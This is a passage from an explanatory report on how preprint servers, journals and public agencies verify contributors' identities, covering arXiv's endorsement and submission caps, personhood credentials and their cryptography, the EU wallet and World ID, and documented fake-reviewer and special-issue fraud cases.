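Bugcrowd allows five attempts at verification before a person has to contact its support staff. This helps honest people with poor cameras. If attempts are independent, an honest person who fails 10% of the time has a one in 100,000 chance of failing all five, but a fraudster who passes 5% of the time has a 23% chance of passing at least once. A gatekeeper that quotes an error rate should say whether it applies to one attempt or to the whole process.

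Journals would probably meet more resistance than Bugcrowd did, because bounty hunters, unlike most reviewers, hope to be paid. Some had already shown their documents to get paid.

### Vouching

When a newcomer has no record and no suitable employer, an established member of the community can vouch for them. The newcomer contacts the member, who tells the gatekeeper whether to let them in, based on what the member knows about them. STM also describes an indirect version, in which a publisher trusts people somewhat more if they often write papers with trusted authors.

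A supervisor who has worked with a student for three years can confirm her identity, her ability and that she wrote the paper. Few other checks confirm so much at once. But the gatekeeper may receive the same "yes" from a stranger who has exchanged two emails with her and can confirm almost nothing. STM leaves open what should happen to someone who vouches for a person who later commits fraud. Without consequences, vouchers have little reason to be careful, but severe ones would make them refuse anyone they don't know well, which would hurt the outsiders vouching is supposed to help.

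The largest working example of vouching is arXiv, a preprint server where researchers post papers before peer review. arXiv calls this endorsement. A newcomer who needs an endorsement receives a six-character code and sends it to an established author in the same field, who enters it on arXiv's website and votes for or against the newcomer. Endorsers must have written a certain number of papers in the field, and arXiv counts only papers submitted between three months and five years ago.

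arXiv requires only one endorsement, so q is 1 in Douceur's terms. A single dishonest endorser could therefore admit any number of invented newcomers, some of whom could eventually become endorsers themselves. The three-month wait slows this down, and arXiv can withdraw an endorsement or suspend someone's right to endorse. But arXiv keeps endorsers' names private, so careless endorsers risk trouble with arXiv but not embarrassment in front of colleagues.

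arXiv asks endorsers either to know the newcomer or to see the paper, and doesn't expect them to read it in detail. An endorser who relies on the paper alone has not checked who wrote it. That mattered less when writing a plausible paper took months of training and work.

Some endorsers have set stricter rules of their own. Martin Monperrus, one of the researchers who created Rachel So, receives many requests from strangers, and more since the arrival of generative AI. In *ArXiv Endorsement Protocol*, he asks for a LinkedIn profile with the site's identity verification badge, then for a complete draft, which he skims and runs through an automated AI review. He endorses only people who pass all three steps. The procedure checks the person's identity and the work, but it doesn't show whether that person wrote the draft, something a thesis supervisor would already know.

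### Why arXiv stopped relying on university addresses

For most of its history arXiv needed few formal checks. Its early users were professional researchers, and its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that it "ran on reputational risk", meaning that people who posted bad papers lost the respect of colleagues who read them. Papers by established authors still usually go through unless something raises a concern. New authors get a closer look, but often a volunteer moderator just glances at the title and abstract and recognises the people involved.

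An invented author has no reputation to lose, and moderators are less likely to recognise names as submissions grow. Yet until 21 January 2026, a first-time author could qualify to post on arXiv with an email address from a reputable institution. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that newcomers now need an endorsement from an established author in their field, while people who have already posted in the same section do not.

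After the change, an author in mathematics may still receive automatic endorsement by having both an institutional address and a claimed paper that a co-author submitted, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page. The address suggests a current affiliation, and the paper suggests that at least one arXiv author has worked with this person. The combination should work better than either check alone because the two pieces of evidence come from different sources. However, a person who has stolen a published researcher's account would have both.

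Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, explained the change as a response to a rising number of fraudulent submissions, many of them AI-generated. He said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. That concern is more about qualifications than identity. A genuine university address correctly identifies a first-year student as a member of the university, so the old check was working as designed when it let him in.

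Independent researchers already faced the endorsement requirement because they had no institutional address to exempt them. One of them complained to arXiv ten days before the change and later published the exchange as *Open Letter* (2026). The researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. According to the letter, arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions and had no list of potential endorsers beyond what its website offered. The researcher argues that a seemingly neutral rule is hardest on people without contacts, and that refusing to discuss an accommodation conflicts with US disability law.

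The letter gives one side of a dispute, and its legal argument is the researcher's own. But the practical complaint is strong. arXiv tells newcomers to find an endorser they know personally, and someone who works alone may know nobody who qualifies. The January rule placed the same demand on university newcomers, who can meet it much more easily because a doctoral student can ask her supervisor. The rule probably also made endorsers harder for outsiders to reach, because more people were asking them.

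The researcher proposed that arXiv accept such papers provisionally and let its own reviewers decide whether to release them. Reviewers would then judge outsiders on their work instead of their contacts, but this would add work for the moderators, whose time arXiv was trying to save. A limited version, such as a small monthly quota of unendorsed papers, might be manageable, but fraudsters would compete for those places too.

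### How SocArXiv identifies its authors

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, also received record numbers of submissions and many AI-generated papers in 2025. In response, it required submitting authors to link an ORCID account to their profile. Its *Moderation Policy* (2025) allows scholarly work only if the authors are "correctly identified".

In effect, SocArXiv requires each paper to come from a human who uses the same identity for every submission. An independent sociologist can meet this requirement in a few minutes without knowing anyone in the field. At arXiv, she would need a colleague's endorsement, which is better evidence of whether she belongs to the research community but is much harder to get.

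A fraudster can meet a requirement to have an ORCID iD as quickly as an honest contributor can. A new iD lets moderators connect several papers to one account but does little else. Moderators still have to check who confirmed the record and decide how to treat honest newcomers whose records are empty.

SocArXiv also restricted submissions by subject. In November 2025 it stopped accepting most papers about AI, with exceptions for some empirical social research. Cohen (2026), the server's director, writes that the pause lasted about three months and was meant to relieve moderators, encourage people to submit AI papers elsewhere and leave time to write a policy. A topic ban is easy to apply because it requires no judgment about the author, but this also meant that it turned away honest authors.

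### Penalties for unchecked AI output

arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose significant use and take responsibility for the result. In May 2026 it announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model had written. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, gave two examples in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026): references to works that don't exist, and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to revise a summary. His reasoning was that if authors miss such things, readers can't trust anything else in the paper.

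Dietterich said that after a suspension, authors would have to get their papers accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting them on arXiv. Sigurðsson later told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv imposes this condition only in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts it after three peer-reviewed papers.

The rule penalises carelessness, which is only weakly related to false identity. The person who invented Dr Varga would avoid suspension if he checked his references. A real chemist who trusted a careless co-author could be suspended, because arXiv normally holds all authors responsible.

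Responsibility also depends on whether the people listed agreed to be authors. Sigurðsson says that outsiders have submitted papers in the name of whole scientific collaborations without telling them. arXiv treats adding someone without their knowledge as serious misconduct and would generally refer it to the institutions concerned, which is a meaningful threat only to people who have an institution. Confirming each co-author's consent before posting would prevent the problem but delay papers with hundreds of authors. For the largest teams, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to find and discipline whoever posted without permission.

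Anna Abalkina and Reese Richardson, two of the researchers who studied paper-mill prices, disagreed about how much the penalty would achieve. Abalkina welcomed it as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills and pointed out that authors can appeal. Richardson doubted that arXiv could enforce it. He cited an estimate that thousands of papers with invented references would appear there every year, and each would need a decision and perhaps an appeal. He argued that authors would have little reason to change if arXiv acted on only a few.

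A paper mill that sells many papers under the same name has a lot to lose from one suspension, even if the chance of detection per paper is small. If that chance is 5% per paper, an account that posts twenty papers has a 64% chance of being caught at least once, compared with 5% for an author who posts one careless paper. But the threat to the mill disappears if it can open a new account after each suspension.

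### The limit of two papers a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators dealt individually with the few people who went far beyond it. AI has removed that limit. arXiv calls the new rule a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

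The server's monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The server also received almost 9,000 support tickets about the September 2026 papers, more than one for every five submissions. Dietterich told Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media, that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

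Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was about 4% more than in September. Submissions had first passed 30,000 in March, so their average growth from March to September was at most about 5% a month, and October's growth looks similar.

One month's total shows that the cap has not reduced the overall load, but it can't settle whether the cap works. The cap targeted a small group, who may have submitted fewer papers while new submitters more than made up the difference. A better test would be the number of papers per submitter, or the hours moderators spent on the most prolific accounts.

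In *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to the hours volunteers have. She argues that a researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory may now get from one result to the next in days, and that the work is still human science if people choose the questions and judge the results. She also points out that rejected submissions count towards the cap, so an author whose two papers are turned down on the third of the month has to wait until the next month to submit another.

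Avasthi is right that the number of papers doesn't measure their quality, so a cap restricts a laboratory with ten good papers as much as one with ten worthless ones. But moderators' time is scarce, and without a cap the people who submit most take most of it. It makes sense to count rejected papers toward the cap, because moderators have to read those too. It might be fairer to raise the cap for authors with a long record of papers that caused no trouble, which invented authors usually lack.

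### Why a cap needs one account per person

A cap of two papers a month per account limits a person to two papers only if that person has one account. Someone with ten accounts can submit twenty. Suspensions have the same weakness, since a person whose arXiv account is suspended can keep posting from a spare one.

Co-authors can get around the submission limit without using fake identities. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noticed that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, and expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. This is harmless for a team of 300 physicists, and arguably how the rule should work. But a paper mill can do the same with its customers, who are real people with real accounts.

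arXiv's endorsement rule makes duplicates more expensive, because each new identity in a field now needs somebody to vouch for it or an existing paper to its name. The cap is therefore only as strong as endorsement. If one endorser approves ten invented newcomers, those ten accounts can submit twenty papers a month between them, and each will be within the limit.

A document check like Bugcrowd's would enforce the cap more directly, by revealing that ten accounts match the same face. But it would require arXiv, or a company working for it, to handle passports from people all over the world, including some who have good reason not to hand them over. arXiv could apply a cap without knowing anyone's legal name. It needs to know only that no two submitters are the same person, which personhood credentials are designed to show.

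## Proving that an account belongs to one real person without naming them

Some honest contributors have good reason to withhold their names. A safety inspector who criticises her own agency's draft rule could lose her job, and a tenant who describes an illegal eviction could lose her home. But an agency that accepts anonymous comments can't easily tell fifty tenants from one landlord writing fifty times. If it asked everyone for a passport, it would catch the landlord but also hold a list of names that a leak or court order could expose.

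A personhood credential is supposed to prove that its holder is a unique person without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues define it as a digital credential certifying that its issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer. A person enrols once with an issuer, such as a government office, and can then use the credential at many services.

The definition sets two requirements. The first is that an issuer must give each person at most one credential and take steps to prevent theft and transfer, for example by making credentials expire. The second, called unlinkability, is that the holder has a different pseudonym at each service and nobody can use the credential to link those pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

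### The cryptography step by step

The holder's phone first generates and stores a long random number, called the secret. After checking the person, the issuer digitally signs the secret. Only the issuer can produce this signature, but anyone can check it with a key the issuer publishes. The issuer doesn't need to see the secret, because the phone disguises it before sending it and removes the disguise from the signed result. This is like signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the signature appears on the sheet inside.

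The phone proves that it holds a signed secret without showing it, because services that all saw the same secret could match their records and recognise the holder. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, you can convince a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, are different without telling him which is which. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. You can always tell, but someone who was bluffing would be right half the time and would have about a one in a million chance of getting through twenty rounds.

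A phone proves statements about numbers in a similar way, but it can generate the questions itself, using a scrambling function whose output it can't control, and so send the whole proof in one message. *A Scalable, Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Identity and Verifiable Data Sharing Framework* (Yuan, 2025) lists the three properties such a proof needs: an honest holder can always convince the service, a cheat has only a negligible chance of doing so, and the service learns only that the statement is true.

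The phone also computes a pseudonym from the secret and the service's name. One method turns the name into a number, raises it to the power of the secret and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. Suppose the secret is 7, the prime is 23 and the agency's name becomes 2. Then 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 13, so the agency knows this person as 13. A journal whose name becomes 3 knows her as 2, the remainder when 3⁷ is divided by 23. Another commenter, whose secret is 5, appears to the agency as 9.

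Anyone could find the secret by trying every possibility, because the numbers in this example are so small. If the numbers were hundreds of digits long, ordinary computers would have no known practical way to recover the secret or to tell that two services' pseudonyms come from the same secret.

The zero-knowledge proof shows both that the holder has a secret signed by this issuer and that the pseudonym comes from that same secret and this service's name. Without the second part, the holder could make up a new pseudonym on every visit.

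### Trying to comment twice

Suppose the landlord with eleven duplicate accounts has enrolled and wants to comment repeatedly on the housing rule.

1. She writes her first comment. Her phone sends it with the pseudonym 13 and a proof. The agency's software checks the proof, finds that nobody has used 13 on this rule, and accepts the comment.
2. She writes a second comment under another name, from another computer. Her phone can only compute 13 again, so the software refuses the comment or lets it replace the first.
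3. She alters her phone's software to send 14 instead. She can't produce a valid proof for 14, so the comment fails.
4. She asks the issuer for a second credential with a new secret. The issuer finds that she has already enrolled and turns her down.

Mathematics protects the first three steps, but the fourth depends on how well the issuer does its job, which is harder when someone loses a phone. If the issuer can't restore the old secret, a replacement credential will produce a new pseudonym, and the landlord can comment again. The issuer could make people wait for replacements, but then someone whose phone really was stolen might miss the deadline.

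The agency also has to decide which name to use in the calculation. If it uses its own name, it can link all of a person's comments on its rules over the years. If it uses the name of the rule, each person gets a new pseudonym for every consultation. That is enough to stop duplicate comments, and it is better for the safety inspector.

Adler and colleagues suggest that a website could instead allow three accounts per person without being able to link them to one another. arXiv could enforce its cap of two papers a month by including the month and a slot number, one or two, in the calculation. Someone submitting a third paper that month would have no unused slot, whichever account they used.

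### What the gatekeeper still doesn't know

When the agency accepts the landlord's first comment, it knows that the comment came with the credential of someone who had enrolled with a trusted issuer and had not yet commented. The credential does not prove that she knows anything about housing, judges independently, or wrote the comment. If a property company paid a thousand tenants to submit its text, all of their comments would pass. A language model may have written the text, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a credential holder can give a verified account to an AI agent.

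A gatekeeper can get some evidence of expertise by asking for a second credential. Adler and colleagues note that holders could combine proof of personhood with proof of where they studied. A reviewer might then show that she has a chemistry doctorate without giving her name. But each added fact reduces the number of people she could be, and in a small field two or three facts may identify her.

Anonymity can also fail for reasons unrelated to the cryptography. Websites see a visitor's network address, which can link visits and sometimes lead to a person. Porcelli relies on Tor, a network that hides this address. Software can't prevent a comment's content from revealing who wrote it, as when an inspector describes a meeting that only four people attended.

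### Ways of enrolling people

An issuer must recognise anyone who tries to enrol twice. Existing systems use three main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | How the issuer finds a second enrolment | Who may be left out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | Checks an official register | People without the right papers, including many foreigners | The state controls the register |
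| Biometrics, such as an iris or face scan | Compares each scan with earlier ones | People who can't reach a scanner or won't use it | False matches, and nobody can replace a leaked iris |
| Social vouching | Relies on members, or on the pattern of who knows whom | People who know no members | A dishonest group can vouch for invented people |

The government route can work without a visit to the issuer because, as Adler and colleagues point out, a passport shows that its holder went through in-person steps at some point. It is also cheap for the issuer, because the state has already done the work of telling people apart.

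Biometric enrolment gets harder as more people enrol, because the issuer has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If one comparison in a billion produced a false match, the system would turn away about 1.8% of honest newcomers with 18 million people enrolled, and about 63% with a billion. A global system therefore needs either a far lower error rate than a single university's system or staff who can sort out the false matches.

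Some designs avoid enrolment by relying on something people already have. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, announced one such design, PACT, in June 2026. It can use an account, a subscription or a phone number. Porcelli objects that these cost an attacker no more than an honest user. They may slow automated traffic, but someone with several phone numbers could still comment several times.

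### Lending, selling and theft

Holders can let other people use their credentials. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts with their own credentials and then hand the accounts to bots. They mainly propose limiting how often each credential works at a service, so that a person who sells access has only one account there to sell. Expiry dates and repeated checks also limit how long a buyer or thief can use a credential.

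Idena, a blockchain project, shows that a strong test at enrolment isn't enough. It had people solve puzzles at the same time, which meets one of Douceur's conditions for keeping out false identities. But people who passed could sell access to their accounts. According to research cited by Porcelli, Idena broke up into hidden pools, most of them run by "puppeteers" who used the members' keys and at best paid them for it. In May 2022, 23 entities held at least roughly two-fifths of all accounts.

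Renting real people costs more than registering fake accounts. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median price of $25. If borrowing one credential cost that much, 1,000 false comments would cost $25,000, compared with $260 at the US price of $0.26 for getting past a text-message check. The higher price might deter someone who wants to flood a consultation, but not a paper mill that stands to gain $600 from one false reviewer.

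Unlinkability makes resale worse for journals. A journal can ban a dishonest reviewer's pseudonym, but it can't warn other journals, because the reviewer has a different pseudonym at each one. Someone who buys a credential can therefore use it to create one false reviewer at every journal. If publishers agreed to put one shared name into the calculation, each reviewer would have the same pseudonym everywhere, and journals could share bans. But publishers could then also track honest reviewers from journal to journal.

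Cryptographers have proposed ways to discourage selling. In one design that Porcelli describes, a buyer could steal the seller's secret, so the seller risks losing more than a single use. Nobody has yet adapted this design to Porcelli's system.

### The power of issuers

An issuer decides who counts as a person. It can refuse someone a credential, withdraw one or issue credentials for people who don't exist. Unlinkability makes these fake people harder to spot because services can't compare their records. The danger is greatest when the issuer is a government and the contributor is one of its critics. In Porcelli's scheme, the state can stop a person from getting new proofs by revoking the underlying identity document, although proofs already on the phone work until the current period ends.

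Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers, so that nobody depends on just one. However, a person can then collect a credential from each. If a service accepts several issuers, the most identities one person can hold there is the sum of the issuers' limits. An agency that accepted three issuers, each with a limit of one, would let the landlord comment three times instead of twelve. That is probably tolerable in a consultation with thousands of comments, but not at a journal that needs three independent reviews of one paper.

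Having more issuers also helps people who can't enrol with a particular one. A scheme based on European identity wallets excludes residents of other countries and anyone without a suitable phone, as Porcelli concedes. A journal with authors all over the world could not rely on it alone. A public agency could accept comments without a credential and label them as unverified, but if officials gave those comments less weight, people without identity documents would lose much of their influence.

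### What users think

For *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust*, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people. Many were sceptical, partly because they couldn't judge the "unknown risk" of a new technology. Their willingness to use a credential depended on what data they would have to provide, whether the issuer was a government or a company, and whether they would enrol in person or remotely. They also saw benefits, such as fairer access for legitimate users of games and survey sites.

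When asked to suggest designs, participants proposed credentials that expire, regular biometric checks and government supervision of issuers. Regular checks would make it harder to lend a credential, but people would have to scan their faces or fingers repeatedly to use a system meant to protect their privacy. Participants often considered face recognition more resilient than fingerprints, though live face swaps may undermine that confidence. Interviews with 23 people can show what worries users, but not how common each worry is or how many contributors would refuse to enrol.

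### The EU wallet in late 2026

The European Union is building the largest public system that could support personhood credentials. Every member state must offer residents a free digital identity wallet, an app that holds official documents, by 24 December 2026. Only three of the 27 had delivered one by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Germany's will launch on 2 January with around 40 partners (Liang, *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*, 2026).

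On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements, which may explain why his forecast was gloomier than the September count.

*eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (III)*, a note from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), explains that the wallet must create a different pseudonym for each service, and that services may reject pseudonyms only when the law requires them to. Separate pseudonyms would protect the safety inspector from services that compare records.

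The wallet's current design would not stop the landlord. Porcelli writes that users can have several pseudonyms at one service, and can delete one and get another, so she could do this eleven times. *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (2025) proposes limiting each person to one or a few pseudonyms per platform to defend against troll accounts. The wallet's designers have kept such a limit as a long-term requirement, but the current version doesn't support it.

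The wallet also falls short on unlinkability. When a phone shows an ordinary signed credential, services can recognise the signature if they see it again. Giving each phone a batch of single-use copies helps, but a malicious issuer could still link them, according to slides from HPI, a German computer science institute. Zero-knowledge proofs would solve this, and one published method takes less than a second on a phone. But it reveals at least one fact about the holder, doesn't include pseudonyms, and is not enabled in the EU's reference app. According to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026), digital rights groups warn that the safeguards aren't ready and that the system could make Europeans easier to track.

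Porcelli's own proposal works around some of these gaps. A single registered issuer would check each person's wallet and give them a limited number of blindly signed tokens to spend on websites. But until wallets limit people to one pseudonym each, anyone could return to the issuer under a new pseudonym for more tokens. He also says that comments and votes need a lasting pseudonym that a site can recognise and refuse, which tokens don't provide.

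### World in late 2026

World, a private project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, already checks that a person is a unique human before issuing them an ID. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how the person visits a device called the Orb, which photographs their face and irises for this check. The ID holder can then give a service a zero-knowledge proof with a code specific to that use, like the landlord's 13.

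A journal that accepted only World's ID would exclude more than 99% of the world's population. By April 2026 World had verified nearly 18 million people, less than 2% of its goal of one billion, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026). The company behind it began laying off staff in June, and some countries have temporarily banned World or opened investigations over privacy and security. In October World made its ID app available in more than 150 countries, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

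Companies have begun to use World's verification system. Tinder can mark the profiles of verified users, and in October Zoom's business customers gained a way for people on calls to prove they aren't deepfakes. World has also offered to put Orbs in clients' offices. Torpey notes that some of the first financial firms to sign up, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought World's digital currency, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand.

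### Whether gatekeepers use these credentials

None of the partners named in those reports is a journal, a conference or a public agency. In 2024, Adler and colleagues discussed public comments as a possible use for personhood credentials, but in late 2026 Porcelli still described the credentials as a concept that had not been deployed. Ide and Sharma count World's ID as an example, so whether Porcelli's description is right depends on the definition. A small trial may exist, but a gatekeeper adopting such a credential now would have little experience to draw on.

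A public agency has the most to gain, because it needs to count people but usually doesn't need their names. Journals and conferences gain less because, although reviewers are usually anonymous to authors, editors need their names to check for expertise and conflicts of interest. A journal could still use a credential to check that three named reviewers are three different people, if it accepted only one issuer and had another way to check reviewers who couldn't enrol.

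## Journals: checking reviewers, guest editors and authors

Many journals ask authors to suggest reviewers for their papers and supply the reviewers' email addresses. If the editor accepts a suggestion, the journal's software emails an invitation to that address. Whoever opens the email can sign in and review the paper under the suggested name. An author who supplies an address he controls can therefore review his own paper, using either an invented name or a real person's name.

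Journals take this risk because reviewers are hard to find, especially in narrow fields. In *Scams Prompt Attempt to Plug Holes in Scientific Publishing System* (Scientific American, first published by *Nature* in 2014), the biochemist Jennifer Nyborg says most journals she submits to ask for the names of at least five potential reviewers.

### Fake reviewers, 2012 to 2017

In 2012 Claudiu Supuran, who edited a medicinal chemistry journal, noticed that reviews of papers by Hyung-In Moon, a South Korean plant researcher, often arrived within 24 hours, which is unusually fast. The reviews looked normal. They were mostly favourable, with a few suggestions for improvement. When Supuran confronted him, Moon admitted that he had written many of them himself. He had suggested both real and invented scientists as reviewers, often with email addresses that led to him or his colleagues. Several journals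 from the same publisher retracted 28 papers. Moon took the blame but added that editors were supposed to check whether suggested reviewers were an author's colleagues or co-authors.

A larger case began in May 2013, when an author told the editor of the *Journal of Vibration and Control* that two people claiming to be his reviewers had emailed him from Gmail accounts. Reviewers don't normally contact authors. The publisher, SAGE, wrote to the Gmail addresses and to the university addresses of the scientists named on the accounts. One scientist replied that he had not sent the email and didn't work in the field. SAGE eventually found 130 suspicious accounts and in 2014 retracted 60 papers, nearly all co-written by Peter Chen, an engineer in Taiwan. For most of the 60, the journal had used only reviewers whom the authors had nominated.

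Large publishers then found the same fraud in many journals at once. In November 2014, BioMed Central discovered repeated attempts to suggest fabricated reviewers, according to its *Inappropriate manipulation of peer review* (2015). Its editors had noticed inconsistencies in reviewers' details, Grant reports in *Mass Retraction*, and in March 2015 it retracted 43 papers from at least 13 journals. That August, Springer retracted 64 papers from ten journals. In *Another Mass Retraction*, Vence traces Springer's investigation to one editor's hunch about the reviewers whom authors were suggesting.

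In April 2017 Springer retracted another 107 papers, all from *Tumor Biology*, some of which had been in print for five years. After the earlier retractions, it had begun screening new papers before publication. The screening found more fake reviewers, and staff then searched the journal's back issues for their work. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, reports in *A new record* (2017) that every fake review carried a real researcher's name and a false address. Some authors may have used an editing company that supplied the reviews, perhaps without telling them. Caixin's *Retraction of Cancer Papers Highlights Corruption in Chinese Academia* (2017) reports that the researchers Springer reached confirmed they had not reviewed the papers.

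By then journals had retracted about 450 papers for fake reviews. An editor who looked up the reviewers' names in the *Tumor Biology* case would have found suitable experts, because only the email addresses were false.

### Corrupted special issues

A special issue is a collection of papers on one theme, often run by guest editors from outside the journal. They choose the reviewers and may decide which papers to accept, so a corrupt guest editor doesn't need to deceive anyone about a reviewer.

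Undark's *In a Tipster's Note, a View of Science Publishing's Achilles Heel* (2023) describes how an alleged scheme worked, according to an anonymous email from April 2022. The organisers took bulk orders for papers through a website, then proposed special issues to dozens or even hundreds of journals, needing only a few to accept. Journals that accepted sometimes appointed members of the scheme as guest editors.

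Others have posed as well-known scientists. In September 2019 the *Journal of Nanoparticle Research* received a well-written proposal for a special issue on nanotechnology and healthcare, with a long list of possible contributors. It seemed to come from eminent computer scientists and engineers at German and British universities. One of the journal's editors inspected the email headers and saw that one university's mail came through Gmail, but this didn't worry him because many universities had moved their email to Google.

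The impostors had bought lookalike web domains a month earlier. One had "univ" where the real address had "uni", and another ended in "-ac.uk" instead of ".ac.uk". The journal gave them access to its editorial system, and about 80 manuscripts arrived. The editors found that most were poor or off topic, but the impostors had already accepted 19. The scientists they impersonated knew nothing about it. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reported that the editors later called the false domains a "trivial trick" that a deeper check would have exposed.

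Similar proposals deceived other journals. Retraction Watch (2021) quotes Jamie Trapp, the editor of a physics and engineering journal, explaining that such proposals use the impersonated researcher's real biography and link to their real online profiles. An editor who follows the links can confirm that the scientist exists, but not that the scientist sent the proposal.

Hindawi, an open-access publisher, carried out the biggest clean-up, retracting more than 10,000 papers between late 2022 and early 2024. All journals together had retracted less than a twentieth as many for fake reviews by April 2017. Hindawi also stopped publishing special issues for part of 2023 because of manipulated peer review.

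### Networks of editors and authors

Journals usually discover such networks one paper at a time. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (2025), Richardson, Hong and colleagues looked for them statistically in *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. The journal had published 276,956 articles and retracted 702. For each of 18,329 editors, the researchers counted the accepted papers that the journal later retracted, then calculated how likely that count was by chance, given the retraction rates in the years the editor was active.

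If an editor accepted 100 papers in years when the journal retracted 0.25% of its articles, about its average, the expected number of retractions would be 0.25. The probability of five or more by chance would be about six in a million. But testing 18,329 editors at the usual 5% threshold could flag about 900 innocent people, so the researchers used a stricter threshold, chosen so that only about 5% of the flagged editors would have been flagged by chance.

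This test flagged 22 editors. A similar test flagged 33 for accepting papers that readers later criticised on PubPeer, a site for reporting problems in published research. The researchers then added editors whose own submissions went unusually often to flagged colleagues, which brought the total to 45 after removing duplicates. These 45 made up 0.25% of *PLOS ONE*'s editors and had handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of its retracted ones. The journal had therefore retracted about 6% of the articles they handled, compared with about 0.2% of the rest.

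Some of that gap exists because the researchers chose many of the 45 because of their retractions. A flagged editor may also have been careless or an easy target rather than corrupt. The pattern of who handled whose papers is better evidence of coordination. One group of editors, active between 2020 and 2023 and based in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to one another. The journal has retracted more than half of the papers this group accepted.

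The study probably understates the problem. It relies on fraud that somebody has already reported, as the researchers acknowledged in Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like 'emptying an overflowing bathtub'* (2025). They could also identify only 8.8% of *PLOS ONE*'s authors with certainty.

Exposing a corrupted journal may only briefly hurt the business behind it. Richardson and colleagues tracked a company called ARDA, which guarantees publication in journals listed on its website. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When Scopus, a major index of journals, dropped a group of the listed journals in 2020 and 2021, ARDA removed them from its website and later replaced them with others.

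In July 2025 the publisher Frontiers announced that it was retracting 122 articles from five journals because a network of authors and editors had manipulated citations and reviewed papers without disclosing conflicts of interest. *Frontiers' Research Integrity team uncovers peer review manipulation network* (2025) also links the same people to more than 4,000 articles at seven other publishers. These links are a reason to investigate those articles but don't prove fraud.

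Several other mass retractions followed in 2026:

- Elsevier retracted 120 papers from special issues of the *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules*, citing "systematic, coordinated, and widespread manipulation" of peer review, according to Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues*.
- *Science of the Total Environment*, also an Elsevier journal, had retracted 165 papers by September, mostly for suspicious changes of authorship or editors' conflicts of interest. Editors had handled at least 50 of the papers despite having worked with the authors, Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026) reports.
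- *Bioengineered*, a Taylor & Francis journal, retracted 119 papers in October during an investigation into suspected paper mills, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026).

Fake reviewer email addresses also remain a problem. *Science of the Total Environment* had earlier retracted 45 papers by the Brazilian biologist Guilherme Malafaia and his co-authors because he had supplied fake addresses for three real scientists. Michael Bertram, a toxicologist in Sweden, learned that someone had reviewed 30 manuscripts in his name. Malafaia denies any part in the reviews. He told Pesquisa FAPESP, in *Use of fake email addresses leads to retraction of 45 articles*, that the journal required six reviewer suggestions per paper and that he had copied the names and addresses from a Chinese publishing platform years before, not knowing they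 were false.

### What AI has added

Paper mills once employed people with doctorates to put their articles together and now also use AI, according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account. Singer (2025) argues in *Confronting the inevitable* that the cost of producing another fraudulent paper is falling towards zero while the cost of reviewing one stays high.

*Fake it 'til you make it* (Linacre, 2026) summarises a 404 Media investigation into Research Gold, a company that sold reviews, meta-analyses and manuscripts to medical researchers and advertised the work as "100% human-written". According to that summary, AI had created the whole business, and the reviewers with doctorates on its website did not exist. The company used these invented reviewers to attract customers, not to referee papers for journals, but an author could easily suggest them to a journal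 as reviewers.

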